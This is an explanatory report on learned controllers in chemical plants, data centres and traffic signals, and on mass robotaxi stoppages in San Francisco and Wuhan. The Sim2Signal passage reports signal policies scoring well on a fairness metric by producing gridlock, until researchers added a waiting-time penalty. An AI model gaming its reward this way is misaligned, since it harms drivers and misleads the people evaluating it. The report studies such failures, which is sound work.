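Here, v is how often the plant breaks its limits, c measures the worst outcomes, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The test simulates sensor noise, delays and other disturbances, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. From these simulations it estimates p, the policy's probability of failure. It adds a safety margin, q, based on its errors with 500 other policies. The policy passes if p + q is at most 5% and is rejected if p alone is above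 5%. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

Without such a test, 29.4% of policies trained by PPO were unsafe, averaged over the two plants, as were 22.3% of PID controllers, which suggests that the conditions were demanding for any controller. For learned policies trained with safety constraints, the figure was 10.6 to 14.2%. Among the policies that the new test approved, 4.4% were unsafe. That figure rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed by 10% from those the test assumed, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%. The test's approval is therefore vulnerable to distribution shift, as are the policies themselves.

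### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The longest-running public example of a learned controller in a chemical plant is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the column until April 2022, when ENEOS Materials took over the business. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat from other processes as possible. Conventional control had failed to do this, partly because the weather and the supply of waste heat kept changing.

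The industrial automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning policy on a simulator of the plant. In *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in Chemical Processing, a Yokogawa vice president says the training took about 30 trials. The companies then compared the policy's choices with live data and past records, including records from periods when something had gone wrong. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and automatic safety interlocks still in place.

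Yokogawa (2022) announced that the controller had run the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product had met its specifications. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that some operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The manager adds that they are now comfortable with it. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after about a year of operation in which outdoor temperatures varied by some 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level.

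An ENEOS Materials manager said at a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored the article on the talk, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, and all the performance figures come from Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials. Even if the claim is accurate, four years is too short to rule out fairly frequent failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, four years without one excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months.

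It is also unclear how well the model coped with changes to the plant. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But it later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The controller's reach is limited in any case, since it operates two valves on one column and anyone on shift can return the column to conventional control.

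### Cooling data centres

Learned control has spread further in data centres, where the main task is to keep servers cool with as little energy and water as possible. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google used in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence actions and chose the most efficient combination that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

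If the software broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically but gradually to a neutral state, to avoid a sudden disturbance. Operators could also return to conventional rules at any time. Google kept the software within a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings, though they still averaged about 30%. This may not have been a learned controller in the strict sense, because machine learning produced the predictions and an optimiser may have chosen the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, but does count trials in two commercial buildings, where the software returned control to the existing system if it found no safe action. That safeguard depends on accurate temperature predictions from the software.

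Meta uses reinforcement learning more directly. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that has set the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021. Meta trained it on a physics-based simulator, which could produce conditions missing from the historical records. Meta reports that the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, while always keeping temperatures within limits. In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other data centres.

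Other developers avoid simulators because a policy that works in one may fail in a real server room. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy that learned from a working data centre's records and then controlled its cooling units in tests totalling 2,000 hours. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the energy saving at 14 to 21%. Such records show how the equipment really behaves, but they probably include few serious failures because operators take care to avoid them.

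## Traffic signals: how one junction's error becomes gridlock

A street between two junctions can fill with waiting cars, much as a buffer tank in a chemical plant fills with liquid. If a signal lets too few cars through for long enough, the queue behind it reaches the previous junction and blocks it. On a busy street this may take about ten minutes.

### How a queue reaches the next junction

The number of cars waiting on a street follows a balance equation:

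n(k+1) = n(k) + A(k) − D(k)

where n(k) is the number of cars in the queue at the start of signal cycle k, A(k) the number that arrive during the cycle and D(k) the number that leave.

Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive at a signal with a 90-second cycle, and one car crosses every two seconds while the light is green. A 30-second green lets 15 cars through per cycle, exactly as many as arrive. If a controller wrongly cuts the green to 20 seconds, only 10 get through, so the queue grows by 5 cars a cycle, or 200 an hour. A single-lane street 300 metres long holds about 40 stopped cars. It fills after about 10 minutes, sooner than the 12 minutes (40/200 of an hour) implied by the average growth rate, because the queue is longest near the end of each red.

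The next stage is queue spillback, which *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) defines as a queue growing long enough to block the junction or road upstream. Drivers at the upstream junction then can't get across even on a green light. If some enter anyway and stop in the middle, they block the crossing traffic as well. In the model of *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026), conflicting cars and trams then have to wait until the junction clears, so the trams fall behind their timetable.

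Restoring the green to 30 seconds doesn't clear the queue, because cars then leave only as fast as they arrive. A 40-second green would empty the street in another 12 minutes, but the extra seconds come from the cross street, where a new queue may form. If spillback goes all the way round a block, each of the four queues is blocked by the next, and longer greens don't help.

### When a whole district slows down

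The macroscopic fundamental diagram plots a district's average traffic flow against its density of cars. Flow rises with density up to a critical point, then falls because cars increasingly get in each other's way. According to *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity* (2011), Godfrey published the first such diagram in 1969, and Geroliminis and Daganzo showed in 2008 that data from Yokohama followed a curve with little scatter.

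An invented district shows why congestion can feed itself. Let n be the number of cars in it, and let

G(n) = 4n − n²/1,500

be the number that finish their trips per hour. This peaks at 6,000 an hour when n is 3,000. If 4,500 cars an hour enter, n settles at 1,500, where as many leave as enter. A crash or a badly timed signal could push n up to 4,000 and the district would still recover. Above 4,500 cars, however, fewer leave than enter, so n keeps rising and G(n) keeps falling, even though demand hasn't changed.

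The distribution of cars also matters, even when their total number stays the same. Two such districts with 3,000 cars each complete 12,000 trips an hour between them, but with 1,500 cars in one and 4,500 in the other they complete only 9,000. A controller that relieves one district by filling its neighbour can therefore cut the number of trips completed per hour by a quarter.

Engineers can respond with perimeter control, which limits how many cars enter a district so that it stays near its maximum flow, as *Structure of road networks and the shape of the macroscopic fundamental diagram* (2023) describes. The cars held back have to wait outside the district, so the streets there need room for them.

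Simulators can understate gridlock by "teleporting" stuck vehicles. In *Slower but Faster* (2026), a simulated network jammed when cars circulating in rings at neighbouring junctions blocked one another. The simulator teleported about 1,350 stuck vehicles per run, compared with 263 under actuated signals, which adjust their green times to the cars that detectors register. Without teleporting, the jams would presumably have been worse.

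### How a learned controller runs a signal

A signal phase is a set of movements that have a green light together, such as both directions of the main road. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network in which each junction has its own agent. The agent observes local traffic and the current phase, picks the next phase from a fixed list and holds it for a set time. *Traffic-R1* (2025) lists lane queues, delays and the state of neighbouring signals as typical observations, with a reward for reducing delay or letting more cars through.

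A simple reward for a signal controller is minus the number of cars queueing at its junction. But a car disappears from that count as soon as it crosses, even if it joins a worse queue on the other side. Suppose one phase would serve 15 cars heading for a street where 14 are waiting, and another would serve 12 cars heading for a street with 2 waiting. The reward is higher for the first phase, which may cause spillback at the next junction.

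Pressure, the upstream queue minus the downstream queue, is a better measure here. The first phase has a pressure of 1 and the second a pressure of 10, so a reward based on pressure favours the second. A max-pressure controller applies the same idea without learning, by picking the phase with the highest pressure each time.

Pressure still covers only adjacent streets, so some researchers coordinate junctions over longer distances. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, regional "manager" agents set goals for the agents at individual junctions. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) aims to prevent spillback by using a traffic model to plan flow along a whole corridor when demand is high. In a simulation of Toronto's Sheppard Avenue, a learned controller that anticipated congestion further upstream cut total travel time by up to 19% compared with the city's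 plan, according to US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026).

Developers can also penalise spillback directly. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the signals that hold cars on a motorway slip road. The penalty starts when the queue reaches 90% of the ramp's capacity and rises to 20 points when the ramp is full, while raising the speed where the ramp joins the motorway from zero to free flow earns 1.5 points. The paper calls this a soft penalty that cannot guarantee that spillback won't happen.

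A learned controller can be rewarded for gridlock. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) first measured fairness by how evenly a junction served its approaches. A gridlocked junction scored very well because it served all of them equally badly. They had to add a penalty for waiting time to stop policies from scoring well this way.

### Failed and short-sighted detectors

Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in one traffic simulator and tested them in another that stood in for the real world, changing one thing at a time. In one set of tests, each lane's detector had a given chance of failing, in which case it reported zero cars for the whole simulated hour. The table shows average travel times in seconds for a controller trained with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and two controllers that don't use learning.

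| Network | Controller | 5% chance of failure | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona (16 signals) | Learned | 86 | 90 | 324 | 421 |
| | Max-pressure | 101 | 106 | 226 | 789 |
| | Fixed timings | 133 | 133 | 133 | 133 |
| Ingolstadt, Germany (7 signals) | Learned | 102 | 109 | 750 | 850 |
| | Max-pressure | 84 | 84 | 107 | 213 |
| | Fixed timings | 107 | 107 | 107 | 107 |

The 20% column is probably closest to a badly maintained real network. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% sent no data for seven months. At 20%, the learned controller was well ahead of fixed timings in Tempe and about equal in Ingolstadt. At 50%, it was far worse than fixed timings in both cities, and the number of completed trips in Tempe fell from 20,901 to 15,431. Fixed timings are a useful fallback because they don't depend on detectors.

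Failed detectors can also hide the congestion they cause. On a 16-signal network in Hangzhou, China, average travel time rose from 398 to 983 seconds as the detector failure rate went from 5% to 70%, while the average recorded queue fell from 5 cars to 2, probably because failed detectors counted full lanes as empty.

A controller can do almost as badly when every detector works but covers too little of the road. At one junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, average travel time under the learned controller rose from 127 seconds when it could observe the whole approach to 2,333 seconds when its detectors covered only the last 100 metres. In the second case, just 81 cars finished their trips in the hour. The average was 183 seconds with fixed timings and 123 with max-pressure control. Few real detectors reach even 100 metres, so this controller would have failed with ordinary equipment. Versions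 adapted to poor sensing did much better, and the best averaged 127 seconds.

However, this adaptation was unreliable and often made things worse when detectors failed completely. It worked best for delays between a decision and the change of lights. These delays caused the largest losses overall, but controllers that predicted the traffic at the time the lights would change recovered most of that loss.

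Each test was run only once, and the results seem to depend on which detectors fail as well as how many. On a three-signal network in Cologne, the learned controller's result was 144 seconds with a 5% detector failure rate but 82 seconds with a 20% rate. The published averages cover whole networks, so they don't show where a jam began or which junctions it reached.

Partial failures may be less harmful if the controller has a second source of data. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) combined detector counts with data from connected vehicles, which made control much less sensitive to cars the detectors missed. The share of cars missed in an affected lane mattered more than the number of lanes affected. *MDRC* (2026) instead estimated missing readings from the remaining detectors, and tested this on a real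 morning-peak record with half of the channels switched off.

### Unusual demand, blocked lanes and new cities

Learned signals do well in most tests of a single junction. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timings and by 34.4% compared with actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11 to 31% less delay than under optimised actuated control. A policy trained on several patterns of demand kept its advantage under a very different pattern. But a simulation of one junction can't show spillback onto its neighbours.

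The gains seem smaller on longer stretches of road. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.9 to 19.9% less delay than actuated control on a simulated corridor in Coral Gables, Florida.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whole road networks with blocked lanes. Two incidents per simulated hour closed lanes at random places, and drivers slowed down, changed lanes or rerouted as they learned of the closures. The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. The "greedy" controller, which doesn't learn, gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars.

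| Controller | 16-junction grid | Cologne corridor (3 junctions) | Ingolstadt region (21 junctions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 302 → 334 |
| Learned, independent | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 243 → 263 |
| Learned, pressure-based | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 285 → 307 |
| Learned, with managers | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 253 → 282 |

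The learned controllers were clearly worth using only in the Ingolstadt region, the largest network. On the Cologne corridor, the existing fixed timings beat all of them, both with and without incidents. The figures also overstate how well the learned controllers perform, because they come from each controller's best stretch of training, and the incident figures come from controllers that trained with incidents.

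A controller can do much worse when its first incident occurs in service. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the independent controller from the normal grid to one with incidents, its average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. It gradually recovered as it continued to learn, but its performance remained erratic, and drivers would have faced the delays in the meantime. Average travel time initially rose by only about 60 seconds with the pressure-based controller and about 25 with the one that had managers.

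Policies trained only in normal traffic often handled incidents better than policies trained with incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the policies trained with incidents overfitted to the particular blockages in their training. More varied training therefore does not always help, although varying demand did help at a single junction. Incidents may have too many combinations of place, time and severity for a modest number of training runs to cover.

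Moving a policy to a new city changes the streets, the demand and the drivers. *Traffic-R1* reports that policies tuned on one city transfer poorly to another. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) treats generalising to new networks as an open problem and proposes using the same learned parameters at every junction. In early experiments, such controllers produced green waves without direct coordination between junctions. In a green wave, a group of cars meets one green light after another.

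### Advice and live control on real streets

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest changes to existing signal timings, which city engineers can accept or ignore. Google (2025) said Green Light was running in 18 cities and had the potential to cut stops by up to 30%. Vancouver began a trial in July 2026, as Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reported.

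Some of Green Light's advice has been poor. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit, and engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the suggestions. Green Light considered only how often private cars stop, so a recommendation could be good for cars but bad for buses. An engineer has time to notice such a problem before changing the timings, and can change them back afterwards.

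Live signal-control systems act without waiting for an engineer. Since August 2025, one has run the busiest junction in Marin County, California, in the town of San Anselmo. According to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it tracks vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best allowable signal plan. It is therefore closer to an optimiser with learned perception than to a learned policy.

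US DOT reports about 30% less time spent in traffic there, a combined saving of 91 hours. Governing magazine attributes the initial estimate of over 30% at peak hours to the vendor, and quotes a town official who puts the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles. That is about five seconds per vehicle. The evaluation covers only this junction, so it doesn't show whether neighbouring junctions now receive more cars than they can handle.

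A larger trial on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, shows a drawback that averages for the main road would hide. *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), from the state transport department, Caltrans, announced that nine signals would switch to adaptive control on 4 May 2026. The system uses AI to collect and evaluate traffic data, and adjusts the signals within limits set by the vendor, Miovision, with advice from Caltrans. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), a presentation to the county transport agency, reports that a westbound morning journey took 38 minutes in May, down from almost 44 in March. For the afternoon peak, one table shows savings, but a chart shows a journey that became 14% longer.

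Delays on the side streets increased, and 20 of the 25 complaints about the corridor in 2026 concerned side streets and left turns, according to TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project Update* (2026). TAMC's *SR 68 Corridor Operations and Safety Evaluation* found that the signals had not increased the road's capacity. The system had mostly redistributed the waiting, which may still be worthwhile if many more people use the main road than the side streets.

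The clearest field test of reinforcement learning on roads involves speed limits instead of signals. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers along 17 miles (27 km) of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The controllers made about 35 million decisions in their first six months, starting in March 2024. Preliminary data show 26% fewer crashes per unit of traffic and 50% fewer secondary crashes, those that result from an earlier crash. A poor speed limit is less able to cause gridlock than a poor signal, because it doesn't stop one stream of cars to let another through.

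### What a conflict monitor can prevent

The conflict monitor switches a junction to flashing lights when conflicting directions have been green together for about half a second. It detects conflicts by measuring the voltage on the lamp circuits and comparing the active greens with a fixed table of permitted combinations. The lights usually keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor.

Other checks can reject a bad command before it reaches the lamps. In a laboratory test of *MDRC* with a commercial signal controller, a small roadside computer first checked that each recommended phase existed and obeyed the timing rules. When Al Rafi and colleagues added American signal rules to their simulations, forbidden requests left the signal in its current phase. The added rules increased travel time relatively little.

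None of these devices would have stopped the error in the worked example, because a 20-second green is legal. The monitor checks for conflicting lights and doesn't measure queues. It can even start a queue by switching the signals to flashing, because drivers then have to take turns. A power cut that turns the signals off has the same effect, and one in San Francisco in 2025 also stalled robotaxis. If flashing lights cut the flow in the example from 600 cars an hour to 300, the 300-metre street would fill in eight minutes.

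## Robotaxi fleets that stopped: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sometimes sent a request to remote staff before crossing, where human drivers would decide for themselves. When the replies came late, the cars waited at the junctions. Three months later, in the Chinese city of Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road on a single evening. Stopping is usually safe for a single car, so the behaviour of both fleets looks sensible when each vehicle is considered alone.

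### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The power cut followed a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The city's transport agency responded two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with records from emergency dispatchers, fire crews and bus operators. The following times come from the two documents.

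| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
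| 17:43 | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in order of arrival. In some cases, the car first sends a request over a data link to remote assistance staff to confirm that it may cross. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They give advice, and the car's software determines whether to follow it. A message normally takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an agent in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach one abroad, so a delay of several minutes must have another cause, such as a shortage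 of free agents.

Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car outside the substation at 14:20 supports her account, although it may have stopped for an unrelated reason. It is also unclear why requests jumped at about 17:00, when signals had been dark for hours. Waymo's staff told the hearing that the cars were meeting more and more dark junctions as the outage lasted into the evening. Nightfall, at about the same time, may also have contributed.

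Waymo still had cars on the streets after it suspended the service. Most cars with passengers finished their trips, and the others had to park or return to a depot, presumably past more dark signals. Waymo told the public about the suspension a little after 19:00 (Mission Local, 2025), more than an hour after it began.

### Counting the stops

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area affected by the outage. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of 1.9 stops per vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with vehicles when it refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis on its page about the hearing.

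More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA. Waymo had to retrieve most of these cars itself, but first responders moved immobilised robotaxis in at least four incidents, according to city records, and Waymo knew of two of them.

Waymo objects that the total doesn't measure its effect on traffic. Some cars stopped because of erratic drivers, congestion caused by the outage, or routine situations such as a crowded merge, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The objection is fair, but Waymo has not said how many stops to exclude. The total also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Together, the 1,593 stops lasted at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the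 cars had obstructed traffic.

The cars also successfully crossed junctions with dark signals more than 7,000 times that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo denies, the cars would have made more than four such crossings for each stop.

The city's records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, but SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call took 53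 minutes, most of it on hold.

Calls to the hotline formed a second queue, which filled up for the same reason as the first. Dispatchers who couldn't get through couldn't tell Waymo which of its cars was holding up an ambulance. They had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem that day only after a text from the mayor.

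### Why asking works until it doesn't

It is reasonable for a single car to ask a person for help when it is unsure, because waiting a few seconds does little harm and a wrong decision at a busy junction can kill someone. Waymo says this policy worked in smaller outages. It failed in a large one because more dark signals and more cars produced more questions, without a matching increase in the number of people answering them.

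Waymo has not published how many requests it received, so the arithmetic has to use invented figures. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Suppose all 70 serve San Francisco, and each clears one request a minute. At 40 requests a minute, the agents are busy 57% of the time and practically nobody waits. At 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 150 after five minutes. A car that asks at that moment has to wait

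150/70 = 2.1 minutes

which is already long enough to count as one of the stops in Waymo's filing. Requests have risen two and a half times, but the wait has gone from almost nothing to over two minutes.

The backlog can't keep growing at this pace, because a waiting car does not reach any more junctions and so stops asking. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each asks a question after an average of 8 minutes of driving. Each car then goes through a cycle of 8 minutes driving, W minutes waiting and 1 minute with an agent. The queue stops growing when the fleet asks exactly as often as the agents can answer:

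800/(8 + W + 1) = 70

This gives W = 2.4 minutes, with about 170 cars waiting. The wait now reaches two minutes after about 14 minutes, instead of after less than five.

But the result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If confusing scenes at dark junctions keep agents busy for two minutes per request, they can clear only 35 a minute, and the equation becomes

800/(8 + W + 2) = 35

Doubling the time per answer makes the wait more than five times as long, raising it to 12.9 minutes. About 450 cars are then waiting, another 70 are with an agent, and only 280 of the 800 are still driving. The equation also does not include the effect on other traffic, which stationary cars slow down and can back up to the previous junction.

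A small outage might raise requests from 40 to 50 a minute, and neither passengers nor agents would notice much difference. Ordinary days give no warning either, because questions about a badly parked van or a closed lane mostly arise independently, so their total varies little. If they average 40 a minute, more than 60 will arrive in only about one minute in a thousand, and 70 agents seem like enough. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars request help at once. A car can't detect how many others are doing so, so a test of one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong.

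Figures on how often robotaxis need remote help would show how close a fleet normally runs to its limit. In a Senate inquiry for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies, including Waymo, for these figures, and all seven refused to provide them.

### Was it the software, the management or the blackout?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The 7,000 successful crossings support this view, as does the roughly one-hour delay between the rise in requests and the suspension. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said the company had not cancelled trips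 immediately because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had also proved too optimistic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the same manager as conceding that Waymo "did not perform well" that day.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is probably true of the gridlock as a whole. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. But it explains less about why Waymo's cars in particular stood still, since other drivers crossed at the same dark signals without anyone's confirmation.

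Some of the responsibility lies with the design of the driving system, even if it worked as intended. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not pause. By this standard, Koopman places too little blame on the software. More agents would have shortened the wait, but waiting at the kerb would also have made a long wait far less harmful.

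Before Waymo published its own explanation, Smith suggested that the data links might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the agents, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog makes the first two less likely but is compatible with the third. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five are lined up at a dark junction, the third can't act on an agent's answer until the first two have moved, and by then the answer may be out of date. A system that treats each request separately could therefore waste much of its agents' time.

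Waymo had outgrown a safeguard designed for a smaller fleet, which does not look like goal misgeneralization. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its present scale, so people apparently chose the rule. Machine learning may have influenced how often the cars were unsure, but Waymo has not said so.

### What Waymo changed

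By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests about dark traffic signals. The alert would have been most useful at about 17:00 on 20 December 2025, when staff could still have acted before the backlog grew. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars can cross intersections there with fewer confirmations.

This second change should matter more, because it reduces the demand for agents. In the example with 800 cars, no queue would form if requests per car fell by just under a quarter. If each answer took two minutes, requests would have to fall by 62%. Waymo has not published figures on how much the change reduces requests.

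Skipping a confirmation also removes a human check, but it is hard to say how much this reduces safety, because remote agents can introduce errors as well as catch them. The Senate report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Waymo told the hearing that, to address the telephone queue, it had trained hotline staff further and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses. The blackout marking applies only to dark signals, so an earthquake or a flood could still make many cars unsure for reasons that the new software doesn't recognise.

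### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, the cars stopped without any known power cut. At 20:57, police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer's estimate of at least 100 cars. Nobody was injured, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

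In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer the passenger's calls, and after about 30 minutes an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but traffic was passing too close for the passenger to get out safely. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency help system responded. The journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

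Another passenger got through on the car's emergency button after about ten seconds of ringing and was told about a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later return. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that a third passenger reached customer service only after more than 20 calls. As in San Francisco, more people seem to have needed help than the company could handle.

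In a preliminary judgement, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure". On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it would publish the results of an investigation. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the stoppage or what it had fixed.

The unofficial explanations differ on whether the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but gave no official source. Carscoops repeats an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data, which would require a working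 link.

The passengers' accounts don't establish why the cars stopped. The automated message and customer service both mentioned the network, which suggests a lost connection. But at least one emergency call went through quickly, so that car still had some connection, perhaps on a separate channel. An error in software shared by the whole fleet could also have stopped the cars together. The Wuhan failure is good evidence that a fleet can stop all at once, but its cause remains uncertain without the results of the investigation.

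Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the San Francisco outage similar to Wuhan's but less dramatic. San Francisco's may have involved more vehicles, since 829 cars operated in the affected area. Wuhan's stops were more dangerous for passengers because some happened in fast traffic. Apollo Go also had less time to react, since its cars seem to have stopped with little or no warning, whereas Waymo had most of an hour between the rise in requests and the suspension.

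Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was suspended for about four months. By early August it was running again in three outer districts, on simpler and quieter roads than in the centre. China had meanwhile stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). It had started issuing them again by 23 July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

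### Stopping as a fallback

A fallback is the simpler behaviour that a system adopts when its controller is unsure, fails or is overruled. Stopping is a good fallback for a car with a broken sensor on a quiet street. On a ring road, stopping puts the passengers at risk of a collision from behind. At a junction, it is fairly safe for the passengers but can delay an ambulance, and no measure of how safely the car drove includes the harm to the patient.

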